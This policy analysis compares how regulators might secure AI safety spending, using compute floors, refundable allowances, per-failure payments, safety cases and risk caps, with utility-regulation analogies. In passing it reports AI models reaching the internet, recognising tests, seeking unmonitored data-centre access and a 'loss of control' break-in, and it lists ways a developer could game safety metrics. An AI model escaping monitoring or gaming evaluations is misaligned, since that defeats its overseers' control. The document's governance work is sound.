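In September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes (KPBS, 2013). A newspaper later reported that PG&E had stopped replacing old pipe 300 yards from the rupture. A member of Congress then asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E, whether the company had spent all the money approved for the work.

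*Response of the California Public Utilities Commission to Representative Speier* (2011) reports that between 1987 and 1999, PG&E received $183 million more for replacing old gas pipes than it spent on them. The rules of the time let a utility use such money for other operations or keep it as earnings. PG&E's underspending is what the theory predicts for a plain allowance like this.

Yet when the CPUC noticed the underspending, it found in a 1995 decision that the replacement programme was on track, and it reduced the budget that PG&E had proposed. Spending then stayed close to the approved amounts until 1999. The gap between approved and actual spending was not enough to show whether PG&E had become more efficient or was putting off necessary work.

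The record is also too mixed to show that underspending caused the explosion. Almost all of the $183 million dates from before 1996. The CPUC found from PG&E's records that, from 2000 to 2010, the company spent more than the approved amount on safety work for transmission pipelines, the large lines that carry gas over long distances.

Overland Consulting, which audited PG&E for the regulator, later found that between 1999 and 2010 the company had not used $50 million meant for the small lines that bring gas to homes and businesses, according to Insurance Journal (2013). But the pipe that exploded in San Bruno was a transmission line. An earlier Overland report had found that PG&E also diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining transmission lines, KPBS reports. This finding seems to conflict with PG&E's records, although "maintenance" and "safety work" may cover different spending.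 PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than it received from customers.

Even with access to PG&E, Overland could not say exactly how the company had used the $50 million, according to Claims Journal (2013). Once money enters a shared budget, an auditor may be able to show that it was not spent on its intended purpose but not trace where it went. Auditors would face the same problem at an AI developer that runs all its work on one pool of chips.

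In 2011, the regulator introduced one-way accounts for some kinds of gas safety work, which required PG&E to return unspent money to customers. PG&E also had to report every six months on which projects it had carried out, and explain why if it had done other work in place of a project it had called high-risk. Without these reports, PG&E could have spent the whole budget on easy repairs and left the most dangerous pipes in the ground.

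These accounts were one of several changes. PG&E also promised to spend its full pipeline safety allowance, and it later received an $850 million penalty for San Bruno. According to a PG&E filing, the regulator set the capital investment part of the penalty against the company's rate base, the assets on which customers pay it a return. Because so much changed within a few years, it would be hard to attribute any later improvement in safety to the accounts.

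### Returning money for work not done

The 2024 price review by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, specifies what water companies must deliver for some of their allowances, such as a length of renewed water main. A company that has not delivered by March 2030, the end of the five-year period, must return the money.

The table compares this with the two kinds of account for a hypothetical company that received $100 million to replace 100 kilometres of pipe. It leaves out any other rules for sharing savings with customers.

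| What the company does | Plain allowance | One-way account | Return for work not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 100 km for $70 million | Keeps $30 million | Returns $30 million | Keeps $30 million |
| Replaces 70 km for $70 million | Keeps $30 million | Returns $30 million | Returns $30 million |
| Replaces 70 km for $100 million | Returns nothing | Returns nothing | Returns $30 million |
| Replaces 100 km badly for $70 million | Keeps $30 million | Returns $30 million | Keeps $30 million |

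Ofwat's method rewards a company that finds a cheaper way to do the same work and penalises one that spends the money without finishing the work. It detects bad work only if the regulator also specifies the quality of the pipe and inspects it.

Several water companies appealed to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) against parts of the price review. The CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations Volume 3* (2026) explains that Ofwat extended these conditions because performance targets can't measure everything that matters in the long term. A company can meet this year's target for leaks while its pipes age. The CMA received 41 requests to change Ofwat's targets and conditions. It accepted two in full and six in part, but did not change the rules on returning money.

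These rules apply to 80 percent of the allowances for improvements, but to only 8 percent of the base allowances, which pay for running and maintaining the existing system. Ofwat has told the public that money from customers is "ringfenced for improvements", which is a fair description of most improvement spending but not of maintenance.

At an AI developer, safety testing before a release resembles an improvement project, while monitoring resembles maintenance. A developer can promise 30,000 test runs on a new model, and an auditor can count them. Monitoring has no finished product to count, and its cost changes with traffic. A regulator that copied Ofwat would therefore find testing easier to protect than monitoring, and a developer short of money might cut monitoring instead.

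When a test is supposed to come before a release, doing it late can be as bad as not doing it. For 40 percent of improvement spending, Ofwat sets yearly targets, with rewards for finishing on time and penalties for finishing late. Southern Water says that for some projects it receives the money only once it has shown that it can deliver them. This protects customers from paying years in advance, but it does nothing to make a reluctant company get ready.

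Ofwat also has to check that companies don't charge twice for the same work. In 2026, it provisionally approved another £3.4 billion of projects on top of a £104 billion investment programme, again with the power to take the money back. According to Ofwat's *£3.4bn of funding set to unlock further improvements for water company customers*, companies had asked for £4.3 billion, but Ofwat judged that £752 million of this fell outside the scheme or lacked enough evidence of need. A safety floor for AI needs a similar check, because a developer could otherwise meet it by relabelling work it already does.

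It is too early to know how much money water companies will return for undelivered work, since most have until 2030 to finish it. The £240 million that Ofwat proposed to take off bills in 2026 is for missed performance targets, not undelivered work (LBC, *Water firms set to return £240m to customers by 2030*, 2026).

### Proposed shares for AI developers

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in the paper on allocating compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead suggests that developers use at least 70 percent of all their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability research.

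A third of the research budget and a quarter of all compute can come to nearly the same amount, but only the first shrinks when research shrinks. Training, research and internal use took about $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026. A third of that $5.9 billion is about $2 billion, or 22 percent of the total. If Anthropic had to use 70 percent of its compute for customers, only 30 percent would remain for research of all kinds, and a third of that would be 10 percent of the total.

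Either proposal would be a large increase for Anthropic. According to Gan, the company estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. If its spending for the half-year followed the same pattern, safety received about $360 million, or 4 percent of all compute. A 25 percent share would be roughly six times as much. The estimate covers a single week and relies on staff's best efforts to label their work, so the true figure could be quite different.

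The AI Futures Project would begin with a safety floor of about 5 percent of compute, close to that estimate. It chose a level low enough to do little harm even if developers used all of that compute for capability research. Regulators could then find out which publication rules work before raising the floor to 25 percent. The group recommends trials with floors between 5 and 20 percent, and would let developers donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

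The customer floor is easier to check, because serving customers looks different from training a model. But a developer could still use customers to help its research, either by buying training data that an outside company generated with the developer's model or by training on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customer data.

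Outside auditors with nearly the same access as employees would check how developers use their chips. AI Futures Project researchers think interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though they would prefer auditors. Developers would also need better records. Anthropic assesses its shared pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Gan. An auditor could currently check the total but not how much of it went to safety.

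IFP, a think tank, suggests that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each, instead of requiring a permanent compute share. Above the threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, protective measures for society or serving customers. The burden would be small if the risks turned out to be small, but developers would still have to start recording how they use their compute before anyone reached the threshold.

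### Publication as a check on relabelling

A developer could try to meet a safety floor by calling capability research "safety". The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate the two, because the developer knows far more about the work and most research probably mixes them. It proposes requiring developers to publish everything they produce with the safety compute, so that rivals would share any gain in capability.

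Suppose a developer has to use $10 million worth of compute to meet its floor. A capability experiment would be worth $15 million to the company if the results stayed secret, but only $3 million if every rival got them too. A safety experiment would be worth $4 million either way, because it makes the product more reliable. The developer chooses the capability experiment if it can keep its results secret and the safety experiment if it has to publish them.

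Publication would fail if the safety experiment were worth only $2 million to the company. The developer has to use the $10 million of compute either way, so it compares only what the two experiments would bring in, and the capability result would be worth more even if published. A developer that can apply new ideas faster than its rivals would have the most reason to choose the capability experiment. The group expects some such leakage. Its modelling assumes that a 25 percent safety share would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research.

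Publication could also make the safety work less relevant. A developer won't want to run an experiment on its newest model if it has to publish the code, because rivals could learn how the model works. It might use an older or simpler model instead, and the results might not apply to the one its customers use. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any progress in capability still became public.

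Many of the tests and monitors that protect the public fit this arrangement badly because publishing their details could do harm. A published set of questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and later models could learn the answers in training. Records from a customer monitor contain private conversations. Unless auditors exempted this work, it would have to share the last 5 percent of compute with capability research or count as part of serving customers. A floor for published research could then make it harder to get compute for confidential tests.

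Alternatively, the group suggests letting developers keep the work private while auditors check that it is safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much the developer could gain by using any new capability insights in its own models, and regulators would adjust the floor accordingly. This would allow experiments on the newest models, but it would again require the judgements about safety and capability that publication was meant to avoid.

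### Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

Gan models one developer to compare taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. A regulator wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe during the takeoff period, but it may not reduce the value of the service customers receive in that period by more than 11.5 percent or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

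If the compute comes from customers, the safety share can rise to 14.8 percent while the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. The value of the service grows with the square root of the compute it uses, so customers keep √(35.2/45), or 88.5 percent, of its value. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

From that point, taking compute for safety from capability research would reduce the danger by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But each percentage point taken from research also delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months. In the model, developers stop capability research at that point and can give its chips to customers. The cheaper source therefore depends on how much compute customers could use afterwards:

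| Share of compute customers can use after the takeoff period | Reduction in hazard per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | Reduction in hazard per unit of lost service, if capability research does | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking compute from capability research causes the same loss as taking it from customers when customers can use 63.5 percent of the compute after the takeoff period. This threshold depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, taking from research causes the smaller loss however much customers could use later, because a large research programme loses little time when it gives up one percentage point. If research starts with less than 42 percent, taking from customers causes the smaller loss even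 if they could use no more than before.

The answer also depends on how much customers value extra compute. If value grows with the square root of compute, doubling customers' compute raises its value by 41 percent. If doubling raised it by only 19 percent, customers would lose less from a later increase, and the regulator should take compute from research too. If doubling raised it by 68 percent, the regulator should take all the compute from customers. Gan cites estimates of token demand that support taking some compute from research, but they measure only how buyers respond to prices in the short run.

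Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to paying customers. That share includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent. Gan also leaves revenue out of the model and does not calculate how rivals would respond. A developer's managers might therefore refuse to take compute from research, even though this would mean the smallest loss to society, because delaying the next model could lose them customers.

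The AI Futures Project's floors would take all compute away from capability research. At Anthropic, paying and free users together received at most 34 percent of compute spending in that half-year, so a 70 percent floor would at least double their share. Customers could probably use some of the extra capacity, since Anthropic has been turning demand away, but any chips they could not use would sit idle or be sold cheaply.

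Safety work is more useful early, because the knowledge gained protects every later model and chips for customers become more valuable as models improve. In Gan's best plan, the developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the growth in capability. Customers lose no more than they would with a constant share, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent instead of 57.7 percent. A floor that starts at 5 percent and rises later would reverse this order. Regulators could avoid this by running their trials before the takeoff period and having the full floor ready when it begins.

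Gan also tested how well a regulator could choose a fixed share without knowing how safety research works. When safety work did not advance capability, the best choice made in advance was within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice made with full knowledge. When it did, the gap could reach 5.9 points, because a regulator that knew this could have set a larger share. In the model, learning how much "safety" work speeds up capability is therefore more useful than measuring exactly how productive it is.

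### A safety floor without a limit on speed

Competing developers could respond to a safety floor by taking compute from customers and speeding up. Gan tests this in the racing model with three developers. Safety knowledge there grows in proportion to

½ + ½√(*s*/5),

where *s* is the percentage of compute for safety. With a 5 percent share this equals 1, and with 25 percent it is about 1.62, so five times the compute produces knowledge only 62 percent faster. Half of the learning requires no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns.

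Safer research also makes speed less dangerous, so each developer has less reason to slow down. The table shows the model's results. The rows marked "about" come from putting the shares into Gan's formulas.

| Rule for all three developers | Safety share | Capability research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 5% | 50% | 75.0% |
| Safety floor of 10% | 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
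| Safety floor of 25% | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Safety floor of 25%, research held at 50% | 25% | 50% | About 46% |
| Research limited to 5%, no higher safety floor | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Safety floor of 25% and customer floor of 70% | 25% | 5% | About 12% |
| Safety floor of 25% and a common research share that maximises joint profits | 25% | Very low | 4.1% |

In the model, when a 25 percent safety floor is the only rule, developers put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers. Real companies could not do that for long because they need revenue, which the model leaves out. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the floor's benefit in the model, but the real share is probably smaller.

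Even without the faster race, the safety floor leaves the chance of catastrophe at about 46 percent. Limiting research as well has a much larger effect, because safety researchers gain both chips and time. With the two floors that the AI Futures Project proposes, the takeoff period would last about 33 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 12 percent. If the safety work advanced capability as much as the group assumes, the period would last about 28 months and the chance would be about 19 percent.

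These percentages all depend on the scenario's assumed 75 percent risk, so they are more useful for comparing the rules than for estimating the actual danger. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a percentage limit gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group thinks extra time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and could also help with safety research.

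### Adequate resources under the EU code

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to provide adequate staff and compute for managing severe risks, and enough time for evaluations. The code does not require them to reserve a percentage of their compute or budget for this work.

This avoids some of the problems with a fixed share. A developer that finds a cheaper classifier can keep the saving, and a developer with a riskier model should provide more than one with a safer model. Nobody has to classify all research as safety or capability, because the duty concerns particular tasks. But the developer is the first to judge what is adequate, and it does so under the cost pressure that the rule is meant to counter.

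Such judgements can differ widely. OpenAI gave SecureBio four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of the minimum often considered necessary under the voluntary standard AEF-1. OpenAI could argue that its own staff had tested the model for longer. A regulator would then have to decide whether the outside test needed more time, perhaps after the model was already on sale.

A developer could make the duty easier to enforce by writing down before each test how rare a failure the test needs to detect. An auditor could then calculate how many runs that requires. If the developer provided compute and time for only a tenth of them, the auditor could ask why it considered that adequate.

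## Rules on results: performance targets, risk limits and safety cases

An output rule sets the result a developer must achieve and lets it decide how much to spend, so the developer gets no credit for spending a lot on poor tests. This works only if someone can measure the result.

### A price on each failure

The simplest output rule ties a company's income to its failures. If *R*₀ is its income when it exactly meets the target, *T* the target, *q* the measured failure rate and *k* the payment for each unit of improvement, its income is

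*R* = *R*₀ + *k*(*T* − *q*).

Suppose an electricity company's customers lose power for 44 minutes a year on average, the target is 40 minutes and *k* is £1 million a minute. Cutting the first minute would cost £400,000, the second £700,000, the third £900,000 and the fourth £1.3 million. The company cuts the first three minutes, which each cost less than £1 million, and stops at 41. It pays a £1 million penalty for missing the target because reaching it would cost another £1.3 million.

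A company paid this way keeps improving until the next improvement would cost *k*, wherever the target is set. If the regulator lowered the target to 30 minutes, the company would lose another £10 million and still stop at 41 minutes. The regulator should therefore set *k* at what a minute is worth to customers, which is £1 million if two million customers each value it at 50 pence.

Companies dispute performance targets because the targets determine who pays. For example, British Gas, which sells energy and pays to use the networks, challenged the British targets for power cuts in a 2015 appeal (ruling in *British Gas Trading Limited*).

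### Power cuts in Great Britain

Great Britain's 14 regional electricity distributors belong to six groups. The interruptions incentive scheme pays or charges them according to the number of interruptions per 100 customers and the minutes the average customer spends without power. The *Annual report* (2026) of Ofgem, the energy regulator, puts net penalties at £50.9 million in the two years from April 2023, though two of the six groups earned rewards.

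In the second year, ten of the 14 distributors clearly missed their target for minutes lost, though most had improved on the year before. This is consistent with the formula, because a company can respond to *k* and still miss a hard target. Ofgem says it deliberately made the targets challenging.

The results from the previous set of rules look better. According to the Energy Networks Association, which represents the companies, interruptions fell by 19 percent between 2015 and 2019/20, and their average length fell from 39 to 33 minutes. One distributor had promised 16 percent fewer power cuts. Western Power Distribution's *Performance summary 2020/2021* reports 38 percent fewer interruptions and 48 percent fewer minutes lost than its benchmark. A payment for every minute gives a company a reason to keep improving after it meets its target, although such a wide margin could also mean the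 target was easy.

These figures include no comparison with companies outside the scheme, so cheaper automatic switches or milder weather could explain part of the improvement. In Malla's US data, the effect of quality standards on outage length shrank to under 4 percent after adjustment. The regulator credited the payments with much of the progress, but it trimmed them in 2022 because it was unsure that customers would pay for more, according to Utility Week (2022).

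The definition of a failure also affects what companies do. Ofgem (2001) told the distributors that only outages longer than three minutes count as incidents. A switch that restores power just before that limit therefore removes the outage from the count. Customers benefit from the switch, but the company earns nothing by preventing ten two-minute cuts in a row. Ofgem also adjusts the results for exceptionally severe weather, which takes some of the worst days out of the figures. It has since consulted on counting short and repeated outages and on larger penalties for very long ones.

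### Disasters too rare to count

Power cuts happen every day, so a year of data shows whether an electricity company is improving. Suppose instead that an AI developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. It has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and halving the risk would raise that to about 95 percent. A payment based on its record would therefore usually be the same whether the developer was careless or careful.

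A huge penalty after a disaster could restore the incentive to do safety work if the company could pay it. Suppose $300 million of safety work would halve a 1 percent chance of $100 billion in harm. The work reduces the expected harm by 0.5 percent of $100 billion, or $500 million, so society gains more than the work costs. But a company that can lose at most $20 billion reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million, so it declines to do the work. The work pays for itself only if the company could lose at least $60 billion.

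Anthropic had enough cash in June 2026 to pay for this disaster, but not for one ten times as large. A smaller developer would run out of money much sooner. Victims would also have to show which model had contributed to the harm, which might be impossible after a cyberattack or an epidemic.

Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year at a 1 percent risk and $500 million at half that risk. The $300 million of safety work would then save $500 million in premiums. That saving depends on an insurer that can judge the work and has the capital to pay the claim. With no past AI disasters to learn from, an insurer might charge a careful developer as much as a careless one.

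Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US nuclear site buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all reactor owners pay into a shared fund. Together these cover roughly $16 billion, and the owners are not liable for damage above that total. The shared fund gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. AI developers would have the same incentive under a similar scheme.

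### What a regulator could count at an AI company

Some results at an AI company are nearly as easy to count as power cuts, but many of those say little about safety.

| Measure | How easily an outsider can count it | How a company could improve the figure without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Very easily | Switch off a filter that slows answers |
| Detection rate on hidden tests | Fairly easily, while the tests stay secret | Recognise the tests, or block far too much |
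| Time to contain an incident | Only with the company's logs | Start the clock late |
| Reported incidents | Easily, but only those the company reports | Look for fewer, or define them narrowly |
| Estimated risk | Not at all; experts have to judge it | Withhold evidence from the experts |

The detection rate suits a quality-linked payment best. Take the earlier example of screening in two steps, where a cheap check escalates some traffic to an expensive one, and suppose the company spends $100 million a year running its model:

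| Change in the share of traffic escalated | Extra harmful requests caught, per 1,000 | Extra cost per year | Cost per percentage point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 5% | 95 | $1.5 million | $160,000 |
| From 5% to 10% | 76 | $2.5 million | $330,000 |
| From 10% to everything | 19 | $44 million | $23 million |

If the regulator sets *k* at $1 million per percentage point, the company escalates 10 percent of its traffic and no more. The regulator does not need to know the company's costs, and a company that invents a cheaper classifier profits from using it.

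A filter that blocks every request would detect every attack, so the regulator also has to charge for wrongly refused requests. Chance also affects the payment. With 1,000 hidden attacks, a measured detection rate of 93 percent has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, or $1.6 million. A large developer could afford that error, but a small host might need a longer test or a lower *k*.

Monitoring agents costs more than filtering chats. OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That would be $20 million a year for the company in the example, so a payment that covers a good chat filter might not cover any monitoring of agents.

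Containment time is harder to use because it depends heavily on when the clock starts. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model within 15 minutes of its reaching the internet, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The response took three minutes counted from the alert, but up to 18 counted from the escape. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a newer system that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A company could truthfully advertise the 35 seconds even if its staff took a day to decide. Containment times also leave out incidents that nobody notices.

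### Penalties that discourage reporting

Suppose a developer has 20 incidents a year and pays $1 million for each one it reports. With good monitoring it finds 16 and pays $16 million. If it cuts its monitoring and finds only eight, it pays $8 million and also saves on the monitoring. Its published record improves even though its models are no safer.

A high number of reported near misses can be a good sign. National Grid's electricity distribution business in Britain trained 6,100 staff in safety, and reports of near misses rose fivefold, according to Ofgem. Its rate of injuries causing lost working time was still well above its target (0.18 against 0.10), so the extra reports do not prove that the work became safer. But a fine for each reported near miss would have penalised the company for the training.

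Another distributor, in southern England, logs any customer concern as a complaint "if in doubt" and has the most complaints in the country. It still beat its target because the regulator scores how well companies resolve complaints, not how many they record. A regulator could treat AI incidents the same way and penalise a slow response or a repeated failure.

Hiding an incident also has to cost the developer more, on average, than reporting it. If a report costs $1 million in bad publicity and legal trouble, and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden incident, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $10 million. US aviation instead reduces the harm to those who report. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it.

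AI developers have no such protection, and their incidents can lead to lawsuits. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit gives developers more reason to prevent incidents, but it may also make other developers more careful about what they write down.

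### Safety cases

When failures are too rare to count, a regulator can ask the developer for a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until convinced by the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, the evidence and a scope. In the paper's sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million a year. The scope is a chatbot open to anyone with a free account, and the developer has to write a new case if later training or better tools improve the model by more than a set allowance.

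No trial could demonstrate such a low risk directly, because by the earlier rule of 3/*p*, it would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. The sketch relies instead on the claim that the model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, because experts have identified the dangerous abilities and tests show that the model does not have them. Once a model has those abilities, that argument fails, and the developer must show that its safeguards hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

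OpenAI endorsed safety cases on September 28, 2026, days after halting work on its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

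Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises a test, set a level at which this blocks the run, and keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. In the multitask model, this raises *b*₂, the reward for safety, for the same people who gain from finishing early. All the reviewers would still work for the company that wants the new model.

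OpenAI has begun to apply the idea, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that safety cases and stricter evidence slow its releases. Four outside organisations examine part of the evidence, but researchers interviewed for WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think this access is too narrow. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the September plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but is not sure it would be enough.

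*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers should need a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. The regulator would list the requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. *Certified Safe* concedes that a complete list and reliable experiments would both be hard to produce, and that a developer could still use an unapproved model internally.

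OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker version, which would require developers to have the most capable models evaluated before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Cost pressure would then affect the government's testing too, because a cut to CAISI's budget would allow models to be released without evaluation. US drug law once had a similar weakness. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 act gave the drug regulator only 60 days to reject an unsafe product, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects.

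### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project would go further and cap the estimated risk itself. It gives the example of a rule allowing each company to create at most a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the company's risk for a coming period, and the company would meet the limit if a weighted average of the estimates did not exceed it.

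The group expects the assessors to examine the developer's plans as well as the model. They would ask what the developer would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if a model were caught seeking unmonitored access to the data centre. They would also need to believe that managers would follow those plans.

The 1 percent comes from a judgement about what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China. The group uses the same example as Gan's baseline, an 18-month takeoff at full speed with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It thinks regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1 percent risk in each gives a total risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 percent.

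But the rule is meant to slow the companies down, which would lengthen the period. If the period lasted 30 months, a 1 percent monthly limit would allow a total risk of 1 − 0.99^90, or 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly limit of about 0.6 percent. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as the period lengthens, or be combined with a limit on the total. The group presents its numbers as an illustration and would adjust the limit as evidence came in.

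It also acknowledges that a 1 percent risk is enormous. The FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The proposed limit, spread over the hours in a month, is about 14,000 times as high, and the outcome it covers is far worse.

The case for the rule is that it rewards whatever reduces risk. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, monitoring more closely or choosing a less efficient design that people can understand, and it could move faster when it had good evidence of safety. Requiring it to spend a fixed share of compute on safety would give it no reason to make most of those choices. However, a company already within the limit at 0.9 percent would gain nothing under the rule by reaching 0.3 percent, whereas a payment for each improvement would reward it for doing so.

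The main weakness is that nobody can check the estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk of disaster at 0.2, 0.6 and 3 percent. The simple average is 1.27 percent, and one assessor's opinion puts the company over the limit. If the true risk were 0.5 percent a month, the company would have a 94 percent chance of getting through a year without disaster, and at 2 percent it would still have a 78 percent chance. A year without disaster would therefore be little evidence of which assessor was right.

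The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. The limit would need competent assessors, and companies would press them to find low risks. A government could use the risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule on compute that applies equally to all companies. The limit would also do little for research that is useful only in the long run. The group warns that a badly run version could displace rules that are harder to game.

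OpenAI has proposed limits on capability instead of risk. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a threshold. For the lowest threshold, the proof would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its own code. The proposal does not specify how the thresholds would be enforced.

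### Current duties in Europe, California and New York

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets a numerical limit on risk or a minimum detection rate.

| Law | Main duties | Type | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Mostly process | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
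| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Process | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Process | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU AI Act's duty to reduce risks comes closest to a rule on results, but the Act does not say how low the risks must be. Under the code of practice, which also covers resources for testing, developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to proceed only if a model meets them. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer can therefore break the law by failing to keep to a precise limit it has set, but it is hard to prove that a developer has broken a vague promise.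 California also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a rule on results, though it set no numerical limit. The governor's amendments replaced the ban with duties similar to California's.

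Penalties in California and the European Union differ far more than the duties do. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, while the European maximum equals 11 days. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden incident, California's fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. Lawsuits and lost customers may deter a large developer more than the fine does.

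### Why legislators choose process rules, and how the rules decay

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer explain when a process rule makes sense. If companies are alike, a regulator can prescribe one technique for all of them. If it can measure the result cheaply, it can set a target. When companies differ and the result is hard to measure, it can use a process rule that requires each company to study its own risks and plan for them.

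Frontier AI fits that last description. Developers use different safeguards and change them within months, and nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. The companies also know far more about their models than any regulator does. A process rule uses that knowledge, but a company can write the required plan without changing what it does unless its managers want to reduce the risk or inspectors can tell a good plan from a bad one.

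Evidence from pollution control suggests that the benefits can fade. In a 2007 paper, Lori Bennear studied US state laws that required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. She found that factories under these laws cut their toxic releases more than others did, but the difference disappeared after about six years. The factories may have run out of cheap improvements, or their managers may have begun to treat the plan as a form to fill in.

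Safety cases can also decay into paperwork exercises, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft only a year or so earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

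Much of AI developers' paperwork describes what they already do. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's existing practices fit California's law and the European code. Such a document is useful to a regulator that tests its claims. For example, if a developer states that it can stop a runaway model within 35 seconds, an inspector could stage an escape without warning the staff and time the response.

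## Who pays and chooses the tester

An inspector who stages an escape must be willing to report that the developer failed to stop it. A tester whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, which weakens rules on spending as much as rules on results.

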